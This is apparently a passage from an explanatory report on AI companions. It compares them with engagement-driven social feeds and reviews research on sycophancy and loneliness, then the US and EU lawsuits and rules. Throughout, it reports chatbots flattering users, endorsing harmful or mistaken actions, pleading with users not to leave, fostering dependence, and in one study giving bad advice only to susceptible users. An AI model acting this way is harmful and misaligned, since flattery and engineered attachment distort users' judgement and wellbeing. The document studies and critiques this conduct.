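Longer studies have observed how people use companions instead of assigning that use. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still heavily involved with their companions spent less time with other people in person and had lower wellbeing. The researchers measured all three in the same follow-up survey, so unhappiness might have caused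 both the heavy involvement and the reduced time with other people. Heavy use at the start didn't by itself predict lower wellbeing a year later.

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over twelve months for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). When they measured loneliness with a single question, more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. Social use didn't predict later scores on a broader measure of social connection, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. Folk and Dunn warn against strong conclusions because their analyses were exploratory.

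A one-off survey is even weaker evidence. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains both. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so the typical young user has someone besides an AI.

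### What flattery does to judgement

The evidence on sycophancy is firmer, because researchers can randomly assign people to a flattering chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 leading models from 2025 or earlier. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also sided with the poster on 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

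The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read one reply. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat. The table compares people who got sycophantic replies with people who didn't.

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying the reply's tone | +62% | −28% |
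| Imagined quarrel, varying its supposed author | +43% | −21% |
| Real quarrel, live chat | +25% | −10% |

The effects persisted when the quarrel was real, though they were smaller. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its replies higher and were more willing to use it again. Telling people that a human had written the reply made no significant difference to their judgement of the quarrel. One explanation, from the paper's 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, is that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person at all. These experiments measured intentions straight after one exchange, so nobody knows how many apologies the sycophantic replies prevented.

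Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it twelve times in three weeks. People given the sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their interactions with other people than those given the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They didn't spend less time with others, and their mood was no different.

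The most likely explanation is that people compared the chatbot with the people in their lives. Those in the sycophantic group felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people they knew, and this statistically accounted for part of the drop in satisfaction. A friend who is tired, or who thinks you were wrong, looks worse next to a chatbot that is always available and agrees with you. But the drop was small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure.

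### Anger, despair and the forums

Outrage involves blaming somebody, so people can become surer that they are right without becoming outraged. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a sycophantic model didn't make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. On this evidence, flattery makes people complacent rather than furious. The passenger may finish the chat certain that she was right to shout at the driver, but think no worse of him than before.

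The nearest evidence on despair comes from Cheng and colleagues, who gave the models 6,560 statements about harmful actions, including self-harm. Most replies seem to have taken no clear side, and the typical model clearly took one in only 1,432 replies. Among replies that clearly took a side, 47% endorsed the action, which suggests that the typical model endorsed about a tenth of all the statements.

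A single statement also poorly represents a student who grows more hopeless over an hour of chatting at midnight. Each reply may match his mood and make his next message darker. Fang and colleagues cite research showing that chatbots tend to mirror the sentiment of a user's messages, and OpenAI admitted that its withdrawn GPT-4o update had reinforced negative emotions. To test for this, researchers would have to follow a whole conversation as the user's distress deepened and check whether the replies steadied him as well at the fortieth message as at the first.

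Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that people don't usually spiral. Participants assigned to discuss emotional topics with the chatbot for a month ended with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than those assigned to discuss British politics. They were no worse off than people in a parallel study who had talked to the chatbot only once, though the researchers didn't randomise people between the two studies. But the participants were ordinary adults in a closely monitored experiment, and presumably few were in crisis.

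Companion users also talk to each other online, where an audience can reward what they post. Fang and colleagues mention a Reddit community about AI companions with 2.3 million members. Suppose a woman posts there that her companion persuaded her to ring her sister, and gets five likes. A week later she posts that it is the only one who has ever understood her, and gets fifty. She could learn to describe a deeper attachment, just as people on social media learned to post outrage, and newcomers could take her posts as normal.

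However, the size of a forum doesn't show what its members reward. Members might equally tell her to ring her sister again. People had similar fears about online groups for self-harm, but researchers who read the posts found a great deal of mutual support.

### Choosing something and endorsing it

The first lesson from feeds is that people's behaviour is a poor guide to what they would endorse. Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed users political tweets that they wanted less than those in the chronological feed. The lesson also holds for companions. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% wanted to carry on with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

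The usual remedy for feeds, asking users what they want, works less well for AI companions. Milli and colleagues could make a calmer feed by asking people which tweets they wanted. But people who have just talked to a sycophantic chatbot say they like it, so a survey at the end of the chat would reward flattery just as a thumbs up does.

Asking users a month later would help with warmth, since the warm chatbots lost most of their lead in Kirk and colleagues' trial. It might not help with sycophancy, because Ibrahim and colleagues' participants felt better understood by the sycophantic chatbot as the weeks went by. The harm appeared only when the researchers asked how satisfying participants found their friends and family. To catch this problem, a company would have to ask users about life outside the app.

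### A few people who talk a lot

A small group with strong reactions can dominate the data used to train a feed, like the 20 people who loved an argument and shared most of the remarks about bus drivers. Heavy users can do the same to a companion trained on its conversations. Suppose 95 people talk to a companion for 5 minutes a day and 5 people talk for 100 minutes. Those five supply 500 of the 975 minutes, so a reward model trained on every reply would get more than half its data from them.

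The lesson carries over to companions, but the effect on ordinary users may differ. In a feed, the enthusiasts' taste can spill over onto ordinary users, who can notice that their feeds have got angrier. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users gave bad advice only to the susceptible 2%, so ordinary companion users may have no sign that anything is wrong.

### Harm that an average hides

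The small average benefit of quitting Facebook could hide a large benefit for a few people, and averages can hide just as much about AI companions. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warmth had no average effect on emotional health, but for every 23 people given a warm chatbot rather than a cold one, one additional person showed a pattern of missing the chatbot more while liking it less. Among people who had both a warm chatbot and emotional topics, the figure was one in 11. The researchers think this pattern is worrying, and at one in 23 it would affect about 43,000 additional people in a service with a million users.

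It is harder to say which users AI companions are likely to harm. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with few social ties who sought emotional support from companions. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) notes that effects also vary with age, how people use the companion and how they tend to attach to others. But Ibrahim and colleagues looked for stronger effects of sycophancy among people with weaker social ties and didn't find them. Protecting only people who are obviously lonely might therefore miss many of those affected.

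Trials of this size can't detect rare disasters either. If a companion drove one user in 10,000 to serious harm, a trial with 2,028 people would most likely contain no such case.

### Switching it off

Turning off X's ranking didn't return people's opinions to where they had been, partly because they still followed accounts they had found through the ranked feed. The one comparable experiment here, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), had a more hopeful result. The researchers paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group, whose members also saw others in person more often. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot.

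The break reduced loneliness, and a difference of 0.16 SD remained two weeks after everyone could use AI again. This result calls for some caution because participants knew which group they were in, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group.

More importantly, 84% of these people used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and they still had colleagues to ask. Someone who has spent a year of evenings with a companion may find that his friends have stopped calling. Turning off the companion wouldn't by itself bring them back, just as turning off X's algorithmic feed doesn't by itself restore the list of accounts a user followed before. Zhang and colleagues found that sustained users saw less of other people, which fits this, but nobody has shown that the companions caused it.

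Switching off a companion can also hurt the user, a problem that feeds don't have. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot.

### What outsiders can see

AI companions are easier to study than feeds in one way, because researchers can test different versions without needing a company to change its product. Kirk and colleagues built their chatbot from a freely available model, and Ibrahim and colleagues wrote different instructions for GPT-4o. No university can build a second Facebook with everyone's friends on it. Researchers could study X's feed with browser extensions, but they had to rely on Meta's staff for the 2020 election experiments.

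Real use is much harder to observe. Other users can see an angry post, but only the user and the company can see a conversation with a companion. Researchers can ask people to donate their histories, as Zhao and colleagues did, but the people with most to hide are presumably the least likely to agree. OpenAI employees helped write the MIT trial, and critics objected to the same kind of dependence in Meta's project. Outsiders therefore need data on companions even more urgently than data on feeds, though the companion data are also far more private.

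### Lessons that need an audience

Much of what researchers know about outrage in feeds doesn't apply to AI companions, because a private chat has no likes to reinforce a user's anger and no community whose anger the user could overestimate.

The same goes for self-reinforcing popularity. Lerman describes the MusicLab experiment, in which people chose among unknown songs ranked by earlier downloads. A few early downloads attracted many more, so the hits varied widely between groups that had started out identical. Users who can't see what other people's companions have said can't follow the crowd in this way, except on a forum or in an app that ranks characters by popularity.

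Several remedies for feeds don't carry over to one-to-one conversations with a companion. Bridging-based ranking needs two groups whose ratings it can compare, and a limit on posts per account needs many accounts. Companions also have no equivalent of the chronological feed to serve as a neutral baseline. Ibrahim and colleagues found that leaving out any instruction to flatter wasn't enough to make a chatbot neutral, so they added a second step to remove the remaining validation from each reply. Cheng and colleagues instead compared models' replies with people's. Both baselines are reasonable, but they differ, so a claim that a companion "amplifies" agreement means little unless it states which baseline it uses.

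Experiments on companions are more conclusive than experiments on feeds because companions have no audience. A companion's reply depends much less than a feed does on what other users are doing, so a trial on scattered volunteers comes closer to measuring the full effect. It still misses the effects of widespread use, such as the student having fewer people to text if all his friends turned to companions too.

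### The case for companions

One could even argue that the whole comparison with feeds is misleading, because a companion can ask a sad boy what happened or suggest whom to call, which a feed can't do. If a widow talks to a companion for an hour every evening, the long conversations may be a sign that it helps her, and a company that cut her off after twenty minutes to avoid "engagement" would do her no good. De Freitas and colleagues add that companions are cheap and can reach people who live in remote places or can't easily leave home.

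This argument is right about what the two systems do but weaker on how they learn. The feed evidence doesn't show that talking to a companion is bad for people, and there is good evidence that it brings immediate relief. But a company that learns from return visits can't tell the widow who feels better from the student who feels worse, which is the same problem feeds have.

The defenders' best reply is that a companion should be compared with what the user would otherwise have. The students in UBC's experiment did better with a human partner, but the experimenters supplied that partner, and the students were starting university among thousands of people their own age. The widow's alternative may be television. The discouraging result for her is that the chatbot did no better than writing one sentence a day, though a trial on first-year students can't show whether this holds for isolated older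 people.

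## How do courts and regulators treat engagement design?

In the United States, it is hard to sue a platform over what its users post, but easier to sue it over how it built its product. Ranking is difficult to assign to either category, and the penalties and orders from the big trials of 2026 mostly concern other things. European law requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their own design. In November 2026, the European Commission used this law to challenge how TikTok learns from viewing time.

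### Why American law separates design from content

Suppose someone falsely posts that a named bus driver steals fares. The driver can sue the author, but Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops him from suing the platform as if it had made the accusation. The protection also covers ordinary publishing decisions, such as leaving the post up.

Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, doesn't cover everything a platform builds. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue the company behind Snapchat after their sons died in a high-speed car crash. The parents said a filter that displayed a user's speed encouraged speeding. Their claim didn't depend on what anyone had posted.

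Infinite scroll and autoplay resemble the speed filter because they work the same way with cooking videos as with sad ones. Ranking is harder to classify. If the student who failed his exam sued over a feed full of sad videos, his lawyers would argue that the system learned from his viewing time and would have done so with any subject. The platform would reply that a feed full of football would have done him no harm, so his complaint must be about the content of the videos.

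Appeals courts have disagreed about whether Section 230 protects platforms' ranking and recommendations, and both sides' arguments have some force. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), one court held that TikTok's recommendations to a ten-year-old girl were the company's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), another held that arranging other people's posts is part of publishing them, so Section 230 protected Facebook's ranking.

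A plaintiff who wins that argument may then face the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. If a feed is the platform's own speech, that limit may prevent a court from ordering changes to it. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform expresses itself when it curates a feed by its own standards, but it did not decide whether this is also true of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A company that says its ranking just gives people what they react to may therefore weaken its claim to First Amendment protection.

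### The Los Angeles verdict

A 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, or KGM, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages.

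The plaintiff's lawyers avoided Section 230 by focusing on features such as autoplay, which they said led to longer and less intentional use. That makes the verdict weak evidence about ranking. The jury held the companies responsible for how they had designed and run their services, and the verdict doesn't show whether it would have found ranking alone negligent.

The judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal in July, but as of 15 July 2026 they had not submitted their arguments. The $6 million award is trivial for companies of this size, but thousands of similar lawsuits are pending. A thousand identical awards would total $6 billion, about a tenth of Meta's profit in 2025.

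### New Mexico's case against Meta

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. In its summary of the case, the New Mexico Department of Justice lists deceptive claims about safety, as well as recommendation systems that steered minors towards harm. The court dealt with the case in two phases.

The first case was mainly about what Meta had told the public. In March 2026, a jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, a total of $375 million. According to DW, the verdict was about misleading people over the platforms' safety for children.

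In the second phase, Judge Bryan Biedscheid, sitting without a jury, ruled on 6 August 2026 that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, a legal category better known from pollution cases. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for treatment, screening and prevention, bringing the total to $942 million. He also ordered changes to the platforms, which PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026) describes in detail.

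| Feature | What the judge ordered for under-18s in New Mexico |
|---|---|
| Ranking algorithms | No change |
| Infinite scroll and autoplay | No change |
| Push notifications | None from 10 pm to 7 am, or during school hours, with exceptions for messages and urgent alerts |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees to show them |
| Time | At most 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram |
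| Meta's chatbots | No romantic or sexualised conversations |

The state had asked for changes to the algorithms, but Biedscheid called its proposals "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". He also thought that orders about ranking would probably violate Section 230 and the First Amendment, because ranking directly changes which content people see. He had already held that Section 230 didn't block the nuisance claim. A court can therefore hold a company liable for a design and still find that it can't order changes to the design's most important part.

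He spared infinite scroll and autoplay partly for commercial reasons. He accepted that these features help make the platforms "highly rewarding psychologically and neurochemically" for adolescents. But most of Meta's competitors use them too, and he thought restricting Meta alone could damage it unreasonably. *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes his conclusion that features used across an industry are a matter for legislatures and government agencies.

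The limit of 90 hours a month is about three hours a day, so it would affect only heavy users. The top 1% of New Mexico's teenage Facebook users spent at least 290 minutes a day there, or about 145 hours a month. The limit would reduce these users' exposure whatever the feed contains, but it gives Meta no reason to make the first three hours less bleak or infuriating.

Judge Biedscheid relied on an expert's estimate that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern that would not exist without social media. The estimate comes from survey data, so it could be too high if mental health problems lead children to use social media more. Biedscheid found the rebuttal by Meta's expert incomplete, and a civil court has to decide on the evidence in front of it. But the estimate covers social media as a whole, so it can't show how much of the harm came from ranking.

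Meta said it would appeal. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* points out that the order protects only children in New Mexico and sets no deadline for introducing the new measures. The five years of supervision can also pause during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. (A $25 billion judgment against Meta in the same state in October 2026 came from a separate case about data privacy.)

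AP's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reported on 7 August that another trial was under way in Tennessee and that the first four of 29 states were due to face Meta in a federal court in California later that month. In April, Massachusetts's highest court had ruled that Section 230 doesn't shield Meta from the state's claims about design.

### State laws on feeds for minors

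Some legislatures have already done what Biedscheid said a judge could not. California's SB 976 and New York's SAFE for Kids Act, both signed in 2024, regulate ranking directly by barring platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The term covers feeds that select or order posts using information about the user or the user's device. Chronological feeds remain legal.

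NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the California law as a restriction on speech. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block the rule on feeds, partly because whether a feed is expressive depends on how each company's algorithm works. But it blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default. Eleven months later, Biedscheid ordered Meta to hide like counts but did not order changes to ranking. An order in a nuisance case is different from a statute, but the contrast shows how unsettled the law is.

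PPC Land reports that on 5 August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled against Meta and TikTok, finding that algorithmic feeds served to minors are not protected speech. If higher courts agree, legislatures will have much more freedom to regulate ranking. New York's law takes effect 180 days after its rules become final, so it was not yet in force when the state's attorney general published draft rules in September 2025.

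### What the European Union requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies whether or not a feed counts as speech. Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their services (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). Article 28 requires all but the smallest platforms to protect minors. The European Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

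Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated analysis of someone's data to predict things such as their interests. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make this option easy for Dutch users to find and to stop switching them back to the personalised feed. The ban on switching users back matters because most people keep the default feed.

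Article 38 requires platforms to offer a feed without profiling, but that feed can still reward engagement and needn't be calm or chronological. TikTok's version shows videos that are popular locally and around the world, and a video can become popular by making people furious.

The Commission has gone further in its recent investigations:

- On 6 February 2026 it issued preliminary findings that TikTok's design was addictive, naming infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the recommender.
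- On 10 July it made similar findings about Facebook and Instagram.
- On 6 November it issued findings about TikTok's recommender itself.

The November case is by far the most relevant to engagement-based ranking. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials consider it the first enforcement action anywhere to directly challenge a major platform's engagement-based recommender. The Commission is concerned that TikTok responds to interest in videos about sadness, isolation or body image by showing more of them. Investigators deliberately looked at videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, to show that repetition could be harmful even if each video was harmless. American plaintiffs draw a similar distinction between design and content.

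The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want and to stop using viewing time as a signal. This would remove nearly all the data the feed gets from the student who silently watches sad videos twice. The demand fits the evidence from automated accounts, but it may not protect someone who sincerely asks for videos about distress.

Officials also said that TikTok's existing remedies don't work well, because refreshing the feed helps only briefly and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. They based their findings on internal documents and about 20,000 videos, but they keep their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. Outsiders therefore can't yet judge how good the tests were.

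TikTok called the EU's findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The findings were still preliminary as of 6 November 2026, and TikTok had the right to see and dispute the evidence before any fine.

TikTok may have better evidence than anyone else on whether feeds that repeatedly show harmful subjects harm people. According to a Bloomberg report that Martin cites, the company withheld a safeguard against such repeated exposure from a control group of about 10% of its users. One of them was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022. If TikTok chose the group at random, its records contain the kind of large experiment that outside researchers lack.

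None of these findings deals with outrage. The DSA's list of systemic risks includes harm to civic discourse, so the Commission could bring a case about angry political posts. But it would have to show that ranking causes the harm, and the experiments on polarisation have had small and conflicting results.

### The proposed KIDS Act

On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would set stricter rules for services that minors use. Article 9 would ban designs intended or likely to encourage compulsive use, including endless feeds without meaningful breaks. The burden would be on platforms to show that their services are safe, rather than on regulators to show that they aren't.

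Descriptions of the rule on ranking differ. LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* lists profiling-based feeds among the features the act would ban, whereas officials told Martin that it would stop platforms from relying *solely* on engagement signals to recommend content to children. The second version could be easy to satisfy. Facebook already uses predicted survey answers to help rank its short videos, so it might comply without changing anything. A platform could also add a survey term with a tiny weight, which would barely change the order of the feed. Members of the European Parliament asked in 2025 for an outright ban on engagement-based recommenders for minors, which would leave less room for such minimal compliance.

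The tech lobbying group CCIA Europe objects that the Act duplicates existing law and that checking ages would create a store of sensitive data that criminals could steal. A second proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, followed that autumn. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) describes the two as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Both were still proposals as of 1 December 2026.

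### Lawsuits over AI companions

Section 230 should matter less for companions, because it protects information that others provide and a companion's words come from the company's own model. The First Amendment is the more likely defence. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to one of its characters. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at that stage and let most of the case proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product.

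Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others, so no jury in those cases will decide whether a companion's design caused a death.

*Raine v. OpenAI* is the case most relevant to engagement. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued in August 2025. They allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to foster dependence through its memory of earlier conversations, its human-like sympathy and its tendency to agree with users. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT repeatedly urged Adam to seek help. Seven more suits against the company followed in November, and none of the eight had reached trial by the end of 2025.

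If the Raine case goes ahead, evidence about how OpenAI trained and chose the model could matter more than any single reply. The parents would still have to prove that the design contributed to their son's death, which is much harder than showing that OpenAI tracked how many users came back.

### Rules for companions

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companions for harm and how they make money from engagement. These are the right questions about the incentive to maximise engagement. But the agency was using a power to gather information for a study, so it didn't accuse any company of breaking the law or require any to change its product.

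The table compares two American laws with the European proposal.

| Rule | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | Tell users that they are talking to an AI, with reminders every three hours; refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services | In force since 5 November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | Disclose that the companion is an AI if users might think it is human; maintain a crisis protocol; remind minors every three hours to take a break; keep sexual images from minors | In force since 1 January 2026 |
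| KIDS Act, Article 14 | Avoid features likely to make minors emotionally dependent; don't reuse their earlier conversations by default; assess risks before launch | Proposed on 17 September 2026 |

The American laws deal with warnings and emergencies. They matter, because a crisis referral could save a life. But a company could obey them and still choose whichever reply was most likely to keep the user talking, as Chai did in 2023. It could also keep answering goodbyes with "before you go, I want to say one more thing".

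California came close to regulating the incentive to maximise engagement with AI companions. An early version of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from encouraging more use or offering rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed. Another bill, AB 1064, would have kept children away from companions that could foreseeably prioritise validation over accuracy or safety, or engagement over their other safeguards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 because he feared it would amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. His concern was reasonable, since almost any chatbot could foreseeably put validation ahead of accuracy with some users.

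Article 14 of the KIDS Act is broader than the American laws and would cover general chatbots as well as companions. It would presumably forbid a reply such as "I exist solely for you". But Roeingh (2026) points out in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that it does not expressly address how companies train their models. Training can produce the behaviour Article 14 targets, so a company would have to remove clinging and flattery from the finished model while the reward signals used in training might still favour both.

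Companies would also struggle to test for dependence before launch. In the British trial of warm and cold chatbots, the difference in how sad people felt when conversations ended grew over four weeks, so a test of a few days could easily have missed it. And there is no agreed point at which a child's attachment to a chatbot becomes dependence.

The limit on memory has an obvious drawback. If the student tells a chatbot on Monday night that he can't see the point of anything, it ought to remember this on Tuesday. The proposal allows an exception where memory is necessary for safety, but a company can't always know on Monday which remark will matter later. Article 14 also applies only to services that minors can use. An adult companion app with effective age checks could remember everything and plead with users to stay, and the rule wouldn't protect a lonely widow who used it.
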